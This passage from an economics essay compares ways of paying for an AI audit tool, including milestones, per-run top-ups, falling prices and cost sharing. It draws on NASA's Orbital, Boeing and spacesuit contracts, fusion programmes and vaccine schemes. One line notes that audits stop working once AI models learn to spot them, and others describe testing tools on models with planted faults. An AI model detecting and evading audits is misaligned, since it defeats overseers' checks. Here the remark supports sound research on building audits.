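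NASA's inspector general thought the agency had paid Orbital about $150 million too early. NASA replied that running short of ways to supply the space station was a greater risk than losing money, and Orbital pointed out that NASA could recover the payments if it ended the contract for cause. Orbital's spacecraft has now been in service for more than a decade, according to NASA OIG's *Unlocking the Future Space Economy*. That success makes NASA's judgement look better in hindsight, but it doesn't answer the auditors' objection to how much money NASA had risked.

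### Boeing's extra $287 million

In 2014 NASA took a similar approach to carrying astronauts. It signed fixed-price contracts with Boeing for $4.2 billion and SpaceX for $2.6 billion, each covering development and six missions. This time, to avoid paying too soon, NASA included a term barring payments for later missions until the company had passed a major design review. A NASA official said this was a response to the 2013 audit. In 2018 NASA waived this restriction for the third mission.

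In 2016 Boeing asked for more than the contract's fixed prices for its third to sixth missions. NASA's procurement office found the request inconsistent with the contract. NASA then asked Boeing to price some extras, including faster production and more flexible launch dates. After long negotiations, NASA agreed to pay $287.2 million above the fixed prices, or $71.8 million a mission.

According to NASA OIG's *NASA's Management of Crew Transportation to the International Space Station* (2019), NASA made the deal because it feared an 18-month gap in flights and wanted to keep Boeing as a second supplier. The auditors considered $187 million of the extra money unnecessary. NASA could have saved $144 million by ordering the fifth and sixth missions later at the fixed prices. It also wasted $43 million on faster production because it began paying for the third mission a year earlier than it needed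 to. NASA never gave SpaceX the chance to offer a solution, although SpaceX needed 24 months to prepare a mission and Boeing needed 32.

Boeing strongly disagreed with the auditors' conclusions about its prices. NASA's Ken Bowersox defended the payments as the value of having two independent American systems, UPI (2019) reported. Both sides accepted that a second supplier was worth something, so the dispute is really about how badly NASA would have fared without the deal. The auditors thought the risk of a gap was small and that NASA could have covered it with seats on Russian spacecraft. (Boeing owned the rights to some of those seats, and NASA bought five from it for $373.5 million.)

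This is hold-up in the other direction. A developer that knows the buyer can't walk away can ask for more than the agreed price, and the buyer may pay. NASA had hired two suppliers to have an alternative, then paid extra partly to keep one of them.

Even so, the fixed price largely held. Boeing has absorbed most of Starliner's extra costs, which passed $2 billion in 2025 (SpacePolicyOnline, *NASA Classifies Starliner CFT as Type-A Mishap, Leadership Changes Coming*). The extra $287.2 million is about a seventh of that. The company took a $185 million charge in the third quarter of 2021 (Defense Daily, *Boeing's Losses Narrow In Third Quarter; Takes Starliner Charge*) and lost another $257 million on the programme in the second quarter of 2023 (Defense Daily, *Boeing Swings To Loss In Second Quarter*).

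A fixed price protects the buyer's budget but doesn't guarantee that the product will work. NASA certified SpaceX to carry astronauts in 2020, and the company had completed 12 crewed missions by June 2026, according to NASA OIG's *NASA's Commercial Crew Program Faces Schedule Delays, Cost Increases, and Safety Challenges*. Boeing's Starliner will probably not be certified before 2027. It had such serious problems on its one crewed flight, in 2024, that its two astronauts came home in a SpaceX capsule.

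In that audit, published in June 2026, the auditors questioned another $127.9 million in payments to Boeing because NASA had authorised flights that might never happen. NASA agreed to all their recommendations, which include delaying payments until Starliner is certified (Howell, 2026, *NASA audit puts Boeing's Starliner under an even bigger microscope*). The auditors also found that NASA had a limited right to see Boeing's flight-simulator training data and didn't use that right before the crewed flight.

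Fixed prices sometimes hold. By March 2026, NASA's contracts for Moon landers had grown by only 6 per cent for SpaceX and less than 1 per cent for Blue Origin, according to Ex Terra's *Auditors Flag Cost Overruns, Safety Gaps in NASA's Moon Lander Programs*. But the landers haven't yet reached the stage at which Starliner's troubles became expensive.

### Fusion

The US Energy Department is trying milestone payments on fusion power, a technology much further from market. Fusion releases energy by joining light atomic nuclei. In May 2023 the department chose eight companies to design pilot power plants under its Milestone-Based Fusion Development Program. According to ANS's *Fusion fired up?*, the companies share the cost and receive federal money only after the department verifies that they have completed milestones.

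Agreeing on the milestones for the US Department of Energy's fusion pilot plant program took about a year. Nuclear News' *DOE opens Milestone fusion pilot plant program to new companies and teams* (2025) reported that the "protracted negotiations" ended only in June 2024. If a foundation took as long to agree on tests for an audit tool, the tests might refer to AI models that nobody used any more.

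The initial federal investment was $46 million, or less than $6 million per company on average. By June 2025 the eight companies had raised more than $350 million, programme manager Colleen Nehl told a webinar, and Nuclear News quoted Nehl as saying that further awards might offer taxpayers a strong return. Investors may have put in much of the private money even without the programme, but a verified milestone should help to persuade them because it shows that somebody with technical knowledge has checked the company's work.

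Several companies had completed early milestones by January 2025, according to DOE (2025). One of the eight, Commonwealth Fusion Systems, has since reported meeting five. The company's *SPARC progress, DOE Milestone approvals reflect CFS power plant maturity* says that the first three concerned its demonstration machine, and the next two were an early design for a power plant and a roadmap for building it.

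DOE's *FY 2026 Fusion Energy Sciences Budget Request* proposed money for the later phases of teams that had met their earlier milestones. In June 2026 the department published a fusion strategy that keeps the programme going, according to Orrick's *U.S. DOE Finalizes Roadmap to Accelerate Commercial Fusion* (2026). However, the administration's budget for 2027 would cut fusion funding by roughly $40 million (Marshall, *DOE unveils road map to develop fusion for electricity*, 2026).

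Congress authorised nearly $500 million over five years for the fusion programme but at first appropriated only $90 million, according to E&E News' *White House forges deals with fusion pioneers*. A company planning for the later stages therefore can't be sure they will be funded. A foundation could avoid this by setting aside the money for every stage at the outset and releasing whatever it doesn't need if it decides to stop.

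It is too early to say whether the programme will lead to a power plant, because neither a design nor a roadmap shows that the plant would work.

### Easy tests and early money

A milestone is useful to the buyer only if projects that are going to fail are likely to fail its test. In the two-stage example, the tool has a 50 per cent chance of working whatever the test, but a better test catches more of the failures before the developer spends the $15 million:

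| Chance that the prototype passes | Chance that the tool works after a pass | Expected development spending |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50% | $20 million |
| 80% | 62.5% | $17 million |
| 50% | 100% | $12.5 million |

If every prototype passes, the foundation pays for the first stage and learns nothing from the test. If the test catches every project that would fail later, expected spending falls by more than a third. Developers have a reason to propose easy tests during negotiations, and the foundation's staff may not push back much, because a string of passed milestones makes their programme look successful.

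NASA had paid Collins, one of two suppliers in its spacesuit programme, $37 million for four milestones when Collins left in June 2024. In return, NASA got some conceptual design data but no hardware, according to Ex Terra's *NASA OIG*. Six months earlier, NASA had made partial milestone payments to both suppliers, although the contract required them to complete a milestone before being paid. A developer has less reason to finish the hard part of a stage if the buyer pays before the stage is complete. Collins's departure also left NASA with one supplier and no competition to hold down its costs.

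Early payments can also be too large. Suppose the foundation offers $12 million for the prototype and $18 million for the full version, almost the same total as before. After the prototype passes, the developer has to spend $15 million for a 62.5 per cent chance of earning $18 million. That chance is worth only $11.25 million, so the developer will take the first payment and stop. The foundation will have paid $12 million for a prototype that cost $5 million to build.

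A developer will keep working only if its remaining payments, weighted by the chance of earning them, exceed its remaining costs. But small developers will push for larger early payments because they need the cash. A foundation that wants to help can pay part of the first stage's price in advance, as Frontier does with its prepurchases, without overpaying for the whole stage.

### Passing every stage and going unused

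The US Air Force paid Northrop Grumman and Blue Origin $787.2 million for meeting rocket development milestones over more than two years, then ended both agreements, according to Defense Daily's *Air Force Paid $787.2 Million to Northrop Grumman, Blue Origin*. It owed no termination costs. The right to stop worked as intended, but a company can evidently keep meeting milestones and still lose its customer.

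An audit tool could go to waste more easily than a rocket. NASA itself needed deliveries to the space station, so it would notice if a spacecraft passed its tests but was no use. The foundation won't be using the audit tool. Auditors might find it too slow, or an AI company might refuse to let them run it on a new model. The foundation could make every payment and never find out that the tool was sitting idle, unless one of the milestones required auditors to use it.

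### Stages for the audit tool

A sensible contract for the audit tool might have three stages: a demonstrator, an independent test on models the developer has never seen, and a year of use by auditors.

For the demonstrator, the developer would plant faults in a small, freely available model and show that its tool finds them. This test is cheap, but it is weak because the developer chooses the faults. The payment should therefore be modest, perhaps no more than the stage costs. At that price, the foundation can afford to fund two teams. If each independently has an 80 per cent chance of passing, there is a 96 per cent chance that at least one will. If both pass, the foundation can turn to the other team when one asks for more money.

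The independent test is the most important stage. Someone other than the developer would prepare a set of models, some with planted faults and some without. The sound models are needed because a tool that flags everything will find every fault. The number of faulty models determines how much a pass proves:

| Faulty models, all caught | Highest miss rate consistent with the result (95 per cent confidence) |
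|---|---|
| 10 | About 26 per cent |
| 30 | About 10 per cent |
| 300 | About 1 per cent |

In a study that tested auditing agents on customised models, training each model cost only about $120, so a test with a few hundred models is affordable if the models are small. Planting a convincing fault in one of the most capable AI models would cost far more, and its developer would have to agree. The contract should say what happens if no developer agrees. A fair arrangement might be to extend the deadline and, in the meantime, run the test on the best freely available model for part of the payment.

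Allowing retakes also weakens the test, because a poor tool with a 20 per cent chance of passing by luck has a 67 per cent chance of passing at least once in five attempts. After a failed attempt, the developer can also study what the tool missed, so the models used are no longer unseen. The foundation should limit the number of attempts and pay for new models each time. It should also insist on seeing the raw results and read them, which NASA failed to do with Boeing's simulator data.

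During the year of use, the foundation could pay in quarterly instalments as long as auditors were using the tool on real models. It should judge use by whether auditors had paid part of the cost themselves and relied on the tool's findings in their reports, not by the number of runs, because the developer could arrange for pointless ones. Each instalment could also depend on the tool passing a new test on models released since the previous test.

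The instalments need to cover the cost of upkeep, or the developer will do better to leave after the independent test. NASA made only 20 to 30 per cent of the price of each Orbital mission depend on the launch or delivery. The foundation may need to hold back a larger share, because it doesn't need the tool itself in the way NASA needed its cargo delivered. But a large final payment exposes the developer to decisions by auditors and AI companies that it can't control. One solution is to split the last stage's money into one payment for keeping the tool available and up to date and another for use.

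A milestone contract also does not cover what happens after the last payment. If the foundation wants the tool to remain available, it needs to add a tail price or a right to keep using the code. It should also ask for a copy of the code and test results at every stage, so that another team could continue if the first one failed or left.

### Grants from the AI Security Institute

The UK's AI Security Institute already ties its payments to milestones, but only loosely. Its Challenge Fund, which opened in March 2025, offers universities and nonprofits between £50,000 and £200,000 per project. According to its *Grants* page, the institute pays monthly in arrears, "subject to submission of milestone-based reporting". In exceptional cases it will consider one payment in advance. Recipients must also attend regular progress meetings and report on their spending and results.

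The institute pays for work monthly, after checking that it is under way. A team that spent six months on an idea, reported honestly and found that it didn't work would presumably receive all six payments, whereas under a milestone contract it would get nothing for a stage it failed. The institute therefore bears nearly all of the technical risk, and the team has to finance only about a month of work at a time. For a year-long £200,000 project, that is roughly £17,000, which most universities can manage. A small nonprofit may be the kind of exceptional case the institute has in mind.

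These terms suit research, where a careful finding that an auditing method fails is worth having. The institute also doesn't have to design a pass-or-fail test, which is the hardest part of buying an audit tool by milestone. But nobody has promised to deliver anything, and the sums are far too small to pay for a finished product. The largest grant would cover little more than 1 per cent of the $20 million development cost in the example, though it could pay for early research that a foundation could use to decide whether a demonstrator is worth ordering.

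## One tool priced three ways

The vaccine, carbon removal and space contracts involved different products, quantities and kinds of company, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of the pricing structure. It helps to price a single hypothetical tool under all three structures instead.

The tool is an automated audit that a developer sells by the run. Each run is a complete audit of one AI model and consists of many test conversations. A run costs less than the $10,000 audits in the earlier example, and auditors order far more of them. They order 4,000 a year for five years, or 20,000 in all. At almost 80 runs a week, auditors would have to test updates and customised versions as well as new models.

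The developer has an even chance of failing and finds out only after spending all the development money. Its costs are equally likely to be low ($20 million to build the tool and $1,000 for each run) or high ($60 million and $3,000). Neither side knows which when they sign. The chance of failure is the same either way, so there are four equally likely outcomes.

The running costs are realistic. At about $2 a conversation, $1,000 pays for 500 conversations, which gives a 95 per cent chance of catching misbehaviour that occurs in one conversation in 170. If the specification requires the tool to catch misbehaviour that occurs in one in 500, the run needs 1,500 conversations and costs $3,000. Simple audits are far cheaper, like the $1 agent in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, and tests of difficult tasks can cost more. Hugging Face puts the cost of running one AI agent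 on GAIA, a set of tasks for general-purpose assistants, at between $7.80 and $2,829. The cost for PaperBench, in which an agent tries to reproduce 20 research papers, is about $9,500.

Cheaper computing may not lower these costs, because the tool has to work on the newest models. Testing those models thoroughly may cost millions of dollars a year, according to *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, published by the research organisation FAR.AI.

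### The three offers

Under the top-up and tail, the foundation pays $12,000 for each of the first 10,000 runs (a $2,000 base plus a $10,000 top-up) and $2,000 for each run after that. Auditors make no co-payments in this example.

Under the falling price, it pays $10,000 a run in the first year, then $8,500, $7,000, $5,500 and $4,000.

Under milestone pricing, the buyer pays $20 million for a demonstrator, $40 million when the tool passes an independent test, and $12 million for each year of service. The developer always completes the demonstrator, even if the tool later fails. The yearly payment is a flat fee for up to 4,000 runs, and it stops if a better tool makes this one useless.

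If the tool works and serves all five years, the payments in millions of dollars are:

| When | Top-up and tail | Falling price | Milestones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrator | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Test passed | 0 | 0 | 40 |
| Year 1 | 48 | 40 | 12 |
| Year 2 | 48 | 34 | 12 |
| Year 3 | 28 | 28 | 12 |
| Year 4 | 8 | 22 | 12 |
| Year 5 | 8 | 16 | 12 |
| Total | 140 | 140 | 120 |

With either price per run, the foundation is equally likely to pay $140 million or nothing, so it expects to pay $70 million. With milestones, it pays $20 million for certain and has an even chance of paying another $100 million, so it also expects to pay $70 million.

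The developer expects to spend $40 million on development, halfway between $20 million and $60 million. If the tool works, the 20,000 runs cost $40 million on average, so before it knows whether the tool works, the developer expects to spend $20 million on them. Its expected costs total $60 million, and its expected profit is $10 million under all three contracts.

### Four outcomes

The same expected profit can come from very different gambles. The developer's profit in each outcome, in millions of dollars, is:

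| Outcome | Top-up and tail | Falling price | Milestones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works, low cost | 100 | 100 | 80 |
| Works, high cost | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Fails, low cost | -20 | -20 | 0 |
| Fails, high cost | -60 | -60 | -40 |

The top-up and the falling price give identical results because they pay the same total and the tool lasts the full five years.

Under milestones, the developer earns $20 million less if the tool works and loses $20 million less if it fails. At either level of cost, this narrows the gap between the developer's results in the two cases by $40 million. The foundation takes on that much of the technical risk and in return pays less for a tool that works.

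A developer paid per run has one chance in four of losing $60 million. A large company might accept that for an expected profit of $10 million, but a start-up would struggle to find investors who would. Milestone payments cut the worst loss to $40 million, but the developer then profits in only one outcome out of four.

The table also assumes that the developer finishes the tool whatever it learns on the way, and milestones make that less likely. Suppose the developer has spent $20 million, a third of its development money, by the time it completes the demonstrator, and has discovered that its costs are high. Finishing the tool would take another $40 million. Success would bring $100 million in further payments and $60 million in running costs, a net gain of $40 million, and an even chance of that gain is worth only $20 million. The developer would do better to take the $20 million for the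 demonstrator, which covers what it has spent, and stop. If the foundation paid by the run, success would bring $140 million in payments and the same running costs, a net gain of $80 million. An even chance of that is worth $40 million, just enough to justify carrying on.

So under milestones, the foundation might get a working tool much less than half the time. The earlier advice to keep the first payment close to the cost of the stage is hard to follow here, because $20 million is about right if costs are high but about three times the cost if they are low.

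### The same gap under every contract

If the tool works and serves its full term, a low-cost developer ends up $80 million better off than a high-cost one under every contract. When the foundation pays per run, the low-cost developer ends up with $100 million and the high-cost one with $20 million. Under milestones, the low-cost developer ends up with $80 million and the high-cost one with nothing.

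Half of the gap comes from building the tool, which costs $60 million instead of $20 million. The other half comes from running it, since an extra $2,000 a run adds up to $40 million over 20,000 runs. Because each contract fixes its payments in advance, any difference in cost changes profit by the same amount. If the tool fails, only the $40 million difference in building costs remains.

Changing the price doesn't narrow the gap between the developer's profits at the two costs. Another $1,000 a run would add $20 million to profit at either cost and leave the gap at $80 million. The falling price doesn't narrow it either, because the foundation sets the whole schedule before anyone knows what a run costs. Only a payment that depends on the developer's actual spending would narrow the gap.

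### When a better tool arrives after two years

The three contracts differ much more when the tool doesn't last. An audit can stop being useful even if nobody builds a rival, for example once models learn to spot it. Evaluators already struggle with this problem, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026).

The next table gives the developer's total profit, in millions of dollars, if the tool works but the foundation stops buying after a given number of years. The first figure in each cell is for low costs and the second is for high costs.

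| Years in service | Top-up and tail | Falling price | Milestones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 / -24 | 16 / -32 | 48 / 0 |
| 2 | 68 / 12 | 46 / -10 | 56 / 0 |
| 3 | 92 / 28 | 70 / 6 | 64 / 0 |
| 4 | 96 / 24 | 88 / 16 | 72 / 0 |
| 5 | 100 / 20 | 100 / 20 | 80 / 0 |

If the tool becomes useless after two years, the developer loses the payments for the last three years but saves the cost of the last 12,000 runs, which is $12 million if its costs are low and $36 million if they are high.

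Under the top-up, the developer misses out on $44 million in revenue. By the end of the second year it has delivered 8,000 of the 10,000 runs that earn a top-up, so most of the remaining runs are low-priced tail runs. Its profit falls from $100 million to $68 million if its costs are low, and from $20 million to $12 million if they are high.

The falling price spreads the money more evenly, so the developer misses out on $66 million. A low-cost developer's profit drops to $46 million, and a high-cost developer loses $10 million. The high-cost developer needs almost 32 months of sales to recover its development cost under the falling price, compared with 20 months under the top-up.

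Under milestones, the developer misses out on $36 million in yearly fees. If its costs are high, it saves the same amount, so its profit stays at zero however long the tool lasts. If its costs are low, its profit falls from $80 million to $56 million.

If there is a 50% chance that a working tool will last only two years, the developer's expected profit falls from $10 million to $7 million under milestones and to $5 million under the top-up. Under the falling price, the developer expects to lose $0.5 million, so it would turn the contract down if it foresaw the risk.

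The foundation pays for this protection. It had planned to pay an average of $7,000 a run under the top-up, but pays $12,000 for each of the 8,000 runs it gets. It pays $9,250 a run under the falling price and $10,500 under milestones, including the payments for the demonstrator and the test.

### Tail runs that lose money

The high-cost figures for the top-up contract rise to $28 million after three years and then fall, because each tail run costs the developer $3,000 to supply and brings in only $2,000.

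Halfway through the third year, when the developer has delivered its first 10,000 runs, it is $30 million ahead. Supplying the other 10,000 reduces that gain by $10 million. A high-cost developer would therefore be better off if a rival's tool arrived at that moment, and it has little reason to keep its own tool up to date. The falling price avoids this problem because even in the fifth year, $4,000 a run leaves a margin of $1,000.

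The developer could also use the losses as a bargaining tool. Kremer and colleagues point out that a supplier with a capped price can threaten to stop supplying unless the buyer raises the cap. A buyer that refuses loses its supply. They suggest the contract oblige the supplier to keep delivering a set amount.

The vaccine scheme's penalty, which made suppliers return top-ups in proportion to undelivered doses, would deter a developer from stopping early here. A developer that stopped after 10,000 of the 20,000 promised runs would have to return half of its $100 million in top-ups, or $5,000 for each missing run, while continuing would cost it only $1,000 a run. But the penalty wouldn't ensure that the developer maintained the tool well.

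Raising the tail price to $3,000 would eliminate the loss. To keep the total at $140 million, the foundation would have to lower the early price to $11,000. The developer's profit over the full term would stay the same, but it would have less protection against early replacement. If a better tool arrived after two years, the developer would make $60 million instead of $68 million at low cost, and $4 million instead of $12 million at high cost.

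### When auditors order half as many runs

So far auditors have always ordered 4,000 runs a year. Suppose instead that they order 2,000 a year for five years.

Under the top-up, the fund stays open until the developer has sold 10,000 runs at $12,000 each, which now takes the full five years. The developer makes $90 million at low cost and $30 million at high cost. At high cost, it makes more than it would with full demand, because it never has to supply the tail.

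The falling price gives much less protection because it drops according to the date. The foundation pays only $70 million, so the developer makes $40 million if its costs are low and loses $20 million if they are high.

Under milestones, the flat yearly fee doesn't change. The developer supplies fewer runs and makes $90 million at low cost or $30 million at high cost, the same as under the top-up. The foundation pays the full $120 million for half the audits. A flat fee gives a developer no financial reason to help auditors use its tool.

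An open fund makes up for slow demand only if the tool lasts long enough for the developer to use up the fund. If auditors order 2,000 runs a year and the tool is replaced after two years, the developer under the top-up has sold only 4,000 runs. It makes $24 million at low cost and loses $24 million at high cost.

### Interest

All these figures treat a dollar in the fifth year as equal to a dollar at signing, but developers and their investors value the later dollar less. At the 25 per cent annual rate assumed in the earlier two-stage example, tying up an average of $40 million for one year would cost $10 million, which is all of the expected profit. So the foundation would have to offer more than $70 million under any of the three contracts.

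The buyer would have to add the least under milestones, because the developer gets some money before it finishes the tool and a large sum as soon as the tool passes its test. The top-up would need the next smallest increase, because it pays more than two-thirds of its total in the first two years. The falling price would need the biggest increase because it pays latest.

Under either price per run, the foundation also has to set aside $140 million at the start if it wants developers to trust the promise, although it expects to spend only half. That money can earn interest, but the foundation can't spend it on anything else until the tool fails or the contract ends.

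In Kremer and colleagues' formal model of contracts tied to promised supply, the supplier's decision depends only on the subsidy's value after allowing for interest. A large top-up that ends quickly works as well as a small one of equal value that lasts for years. But products in their model never become obsolete. A developer that fears its tool will be replaced will discount late payments much more heavily, so it will strongly prefer the top-up that ends quickly.

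Even a large payment on success may come too late to help a developer raise money. Gavi's scheme to encourage vaccine manufacturing in Africa pays its first lump sum only when the World Health Organization approves a vaccine for purchase by UN agencies. MedAccess (2025), a British social enterprise, says some lenders have been reluctant to finance the work before that point. It proposed up to $50 million of guarantee-backed finance to fill the gap. The equivalent for the audit tool would be a contract that paid for passing the independent test but not for the demonstrator.

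### Combining a milestone with a top-up

A foundation can combine pricing structures. Frontier often makes a small prepurchase from a company before signing an offtake agreement with it, and Gavi's African scheme puts a milestone and a top-up in the same contract. Under Gavi's *Annex A* (2026), a manufacturer receives between $10 million and $25 million when its vaccine is approved, then between 30 and 50 cents for each dose it delivers through UNICEF's tenders. For most priority vaccines produced entirely in Africa, the payments are $20 million and 50 cents, so the lump sum equals the top-ups on 40 million doses. No manufacturer can collect more than $250 million.

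It is too early to judge the results. The scheme opened in 2024, and in May 2026 Gavi (2026) still expected to make its first payment later that year. It had helped to secure 13 agreements to transfer vaccine technology to African manufacturers. But a manufacturer without orders gains nothing from a top-up, and Gavi also proposed using part of an extra $189 million to buy up to 70 million doses from these new producers.

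A similar mixture could work for the audit tool. Suppose the foundation pays $20 million for the demonstrator, as before, but nothing for passing the test. It pays $8,000 for each of the first 8,000 runs and $3,000 for each later one. This replaces the $40 million test payment with a $5,000 top-up on each of the first 8,000 runs, and the yearly fee with a base price of $3,000 for every run.

If the tool works and auditors use it fully for five years, the foundation pays $120 million, as it does under milestones. The foundation's expected payment is still $70 million, and the developer's expected profit is still $10 million. The developer's profit in each of the four original outcomes is also unchanged. Even if a better tool arrives after two years, the developer makes the same amount as before, either $56 million or nothing.

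The mixture differs from milestones when auditors use the tool less than expected or stop sooner. The foundation's payments in millions of dollars are:

| What happens | Top-up and tail | Falling price | Milestones | Milestone and top-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The tool fails | 0 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Full use for five years | 140 | 140 | 120 | 120 |
| Full use, replaced after two years | 96 | 74 | 84 | 84 |
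| Full use, replaced after one year | 48 | 40 | 72 | 52 |
| Half use for five years | 120 | 70 | 120 | 90 |
| Passes the test, never used | 0 | 0 | 60 | 20 |

The last row is the strongest reason for the foundation to prefer the mixture. If no auditor wants the tool, the foundation pays $60 million under milestones, even if it stops the yearly fee at once, but $20 million under the mixture. The tail price also covers the high running cost, so the developer never has to sell a run at a loss.

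The developer takes on more risk in exchange. If its costs are high and a better tool arrives after one year, it loses $20 million, but it would break even under milestones. If auditors never use the tool, the developer loses $40 million.

The foundation could take back part of that risk by guaranteeing to pay for the first 4,000 runs even if auditors don't order them. If nobody used the tool, the foundation would pay $52 million instead of $20 million, and a high-cost developer would lose $8 million instead of $40 million. The foundation would still pay less than it would for an unused tool under milestones, and the developer could show its investors $52 million of payments that didn't depend on auditors. Investors would still have to worry about the developer's costs, because the guarantee doesn't change the $80 million gap between low and high costs.

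## Setting the price when the developer's cost is unknown

Under all three contracts for the foundation's audit tool, a developer with low costs ended up $80 million better off than one with high costs, because each contract fixed the payments before anyone knew the cost. The foundation can think harder about how much to offer, or agree to pay part of any extra cost.

### A low offer or a high one

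So far we have assumed that neither side knows the developer's cost when they sign. But a team that has already built a prototype may have a good idea of the cost, while the foundation still knows only that low and high costs are equally likely.

Suppose the foundation pays only if the tool works. A low-cost developer spends $20 million for an even chance of success, so it has to earn $40 million above its running costs when it succeeds. Running the tool costs another $20 million, so its reservation price is $60 million, or $3,000 a run. A high-cost developer has to earn $120 million above running costs of $60 million, so its reservation price is $180 million, or $9,000 a run.

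The foundation's earlier offer of $140 million is now a poor choice, because a high-cost developer would reject it and a low-cost developer would accept $60 million. The same is true of any offer between $60 million and $180 million, so the foundation should offer either $60 million or $180 million.

Let V be the value of a working tool to the foundation. If it offers $60 million, there is an even chance that the developer has low costs and accepts, and then an even chance that the tool works. The foundation's expected gain is a quarter of (V − 60), in millions of dollars. If it offers $180 million, either kind of developer accepts and the expected gain is half of (V − 180). The high offer is better when

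½(V − 180) > ¼(V − 60), which means V > 300.

So the foundation should offer the high price if a working tool is worth more than $300 million to it ($15,000 a run). The chance of technical failure doesn't affect this threshold, because the foundation pays nothing for a failure under either offer.

More generally, if q is the chance that the developer has high costs, the high offer is better when V is greater than 60 + 120/q. The tool has to be worth more than $660 million if q is one in five, but only more than $210 million if q is four in five.

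Offering too much and offering too little rarely lead to equal losses. Suppose the tool is worth $500 million. If the foundation offers $180 million to a low-cost developer, it overpays by $120 million when the tool works, or $60 million on average. If it offers $60 million to a high-cost developer, it gets no tool and misses an expected gain of $160 million. If the tool is worth only $200 million, failing to hire a high-cost developer loses the foundation just $10 million on average, so it should make the low offer and accept the risk that nobody takes it.

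A buyer can pay less by signing before the developer knows its own costs. At that stage, a developer that cares only about its average profit will accept $120 million, halfway between the two reservation prices. Kremer and colleagues make the same point about vaccines, noting that a firm has less private information early on, so the donor has to give away less to get it to sign. But the developer may later discover that its costs are high and stop. If it discovers this after spending the first $20 million, finishing would cost another $40 million for an even chance of earning $60 million above running costs, or $30 million on average, so it would give up.

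### The vaccine designers' calculation

Kremer and colleagues, the economists behind the pneumococcal scheme, make a similar comparison when they ask whether the donors should have set the price at $2 a dose instead of $3.50. The lower price would have saved $1.50 a dose, which could have paid for other health care, but the manufacturers might have refused to supply the vaccine.

They estimate that each dose saves 0.063 years of healthy life. At the lower price a dose would cost the donors and Gavi $3.55, made up of the $2, an average top-up of 75 cents and $1 for delivery, less the country's 20-cent co-payment. If a dollar spent on other health care buys h years of healthy life, the two prices are equally good when the risk of refusal at $2 is

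1.50h / (0.063 − 3.55h).

The top of the fraction is the health that the saving would buy elsewhere, and the bottom is what the world loses if the dose is never supplied. Kremer and colleagues give the result for several values of h in the appendix to the published paper:

| Cost of a year of healthy life by other means | Risk of refusal at which $2 and $3.50 are equally good |
|---|---|
| $4,914 | 0.5 per cent |
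| $1,638 | 1.5 per cent |
| $1,000 | 2.5 per cent |
| $500 | 5.4 per cent |
| $150 | 25.4 per cent |

The best-known version of the claim, in the paper's main text, is that $3.50 was the better price if $2 carried even a 4 per cent risk of refusal. This assumes that the savings would buy health care that just meets the World Health Organization's standard for "highly cost effective". But the table puts that standard at $1,638, where the threshold is 1.5 per cent. A 4 per cent threshold corresponds to alternatives costing about $650. The threshold is sensitive to how the donors would use the savings, as the text notes.

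The calculation also assumes that the companies were certain to accept $3.50, and that the price affects only whether they take part, not how much they supply or how soon. Kremer and his co-authors say that relaxing the second assumption would strengthen the case for the higher price.

Critics of the scheme could fairly object that this reasoning favours suppliers, because the vaccine is so valuable that almost any price looks better than a small risk of going without it. With other health care at $1,638, the same formula makes $5 a better price than $3.50 if $3.50 carries a risk of refusal above about 1.5 per cent. The reason to stop raising the price has to come from outside the formula, from an estimate of how quickly the risk of refusal falls as the price rises. Much of the information for that estimate comes from companies that gain by exaggerating the risk.

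The last row of the table gives the critics more support. A donor that could save a year of healthy life elsewhere for $150 should prefer the $2 price unless the chance of refusal is above a quarter.

An AI safety funder has no equivalent of the 0.063 years per dose, so its estimate of V will be rough. It must also consider what else it could do with the money. If it estimates that a dollar spent on its next-best project does $1.50 worth of good, the tool must be worth at least $450 million to justify the high offer. The funder should write down its estimate of V before it talks to developers, since a negotiator who wants a deal will be tempted to raise it.

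### Paying part of the extra cost

To narrow the $80 million gap, the payment has to depend on what the developer spends. The simplest rule is:

payment = agreed sum + s × (audited cost − expected cost)

Here s is the share of any overrun that the buyer pays and of any saving that the buyer keeps. The contract is fixed-price when s is zero and cost-plus when s is one. Under cost-plus, the buyer covers the whole cost and pays a fixed profit.

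Go back to the case in which neither side knows the cost at signing. Developing a working tool and supplying all 20,000 runs costs $40 million if costs are low and $120 million if they are high, so the expected cost is $80 million. With an agreed sum of $140 million, the results in millions of dollars are:

| Buyer's share, s | Payment at low / high cost | Developer's profit at low / high cost |
|---|---|---|
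| 0 | 140 / 140 | 100 / 20 |
| 0.25 | 130 / 150 | 90 / 30 |
| 0.5 | 120 / 160 | 80 / 40 |
| 1 | 100 / 180 | 60 / 60 |

Setting s to 0.5 reduces the gap from $80 million to $40 million. The foundation's expected payment stays at $70 million and the developer's expected profit at $10 million. Cost sharing on these terms helps only a developer that succeeds, because the foundation pays nothing if the tool fails. The developer then still loses $20 million or $60 million, depending on its cost.

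Sharing also makes it cheaper to attract a developer that already knows its costs. If s is 0.5 and the agreed sum is $160 million, the high-cost developer receives the $180 million it needs and the low-cost one receives $140 million. The foundation saves $40 million whenever a low-cost developer succeeds, and the tool needs to be worth only $260 million to justify an offer that both kinds would accept.

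The low-cost developer still gets far more than the $60 million it needs. To remove the excess, the foundation would have to set s at 1.5 and pay $1.50 for each extra dollar of cost, so the developer would profit by wasting money. US federal buyers are not allowed to use the closest real equivalent, a fee set as a percentage of cost, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Contract Types* (2010).

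### Weaker reasons to economise

Under a fixed price, a developer that saves $1 million keeps all of it. If s is 0.5, it keeps only $500,000, so it won't pursue the saving if doing so takes effort it values at $600,000.

The size of this loss depends on how quickly savings become harder to find. Chu and Sappington, in *Simple Cost Sharing Contracts*, assume that the developer's trouble rises with the square of the saving. Suppose that under a fixed price the developer would cut its costs by $20 million with $10 million worth of trouble, a net gain of $10 million. If the buyer bears half the cost, the developer cuts costs by $10 million with $2.5 million worth of trouble, and the net gain is $7.5 million, a quarter less. If the buyer bears a tenth of the cost, only 1 per cent of the gain is lost, and if the buyer bears all of it, the whole gain is lost.

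This helps to explain a result in *Bidding for Contracts* (McAfee and McMillan, 1986) for buyers who choose among several bidders. The best contract of this simple form is never cost-plus. It may be a fixed price, but usually the two sides share the cost. Sharing also encourages competition, because it reduces the high-cost bidder's disadvantage, so its rivals have to bid lower to beat it.

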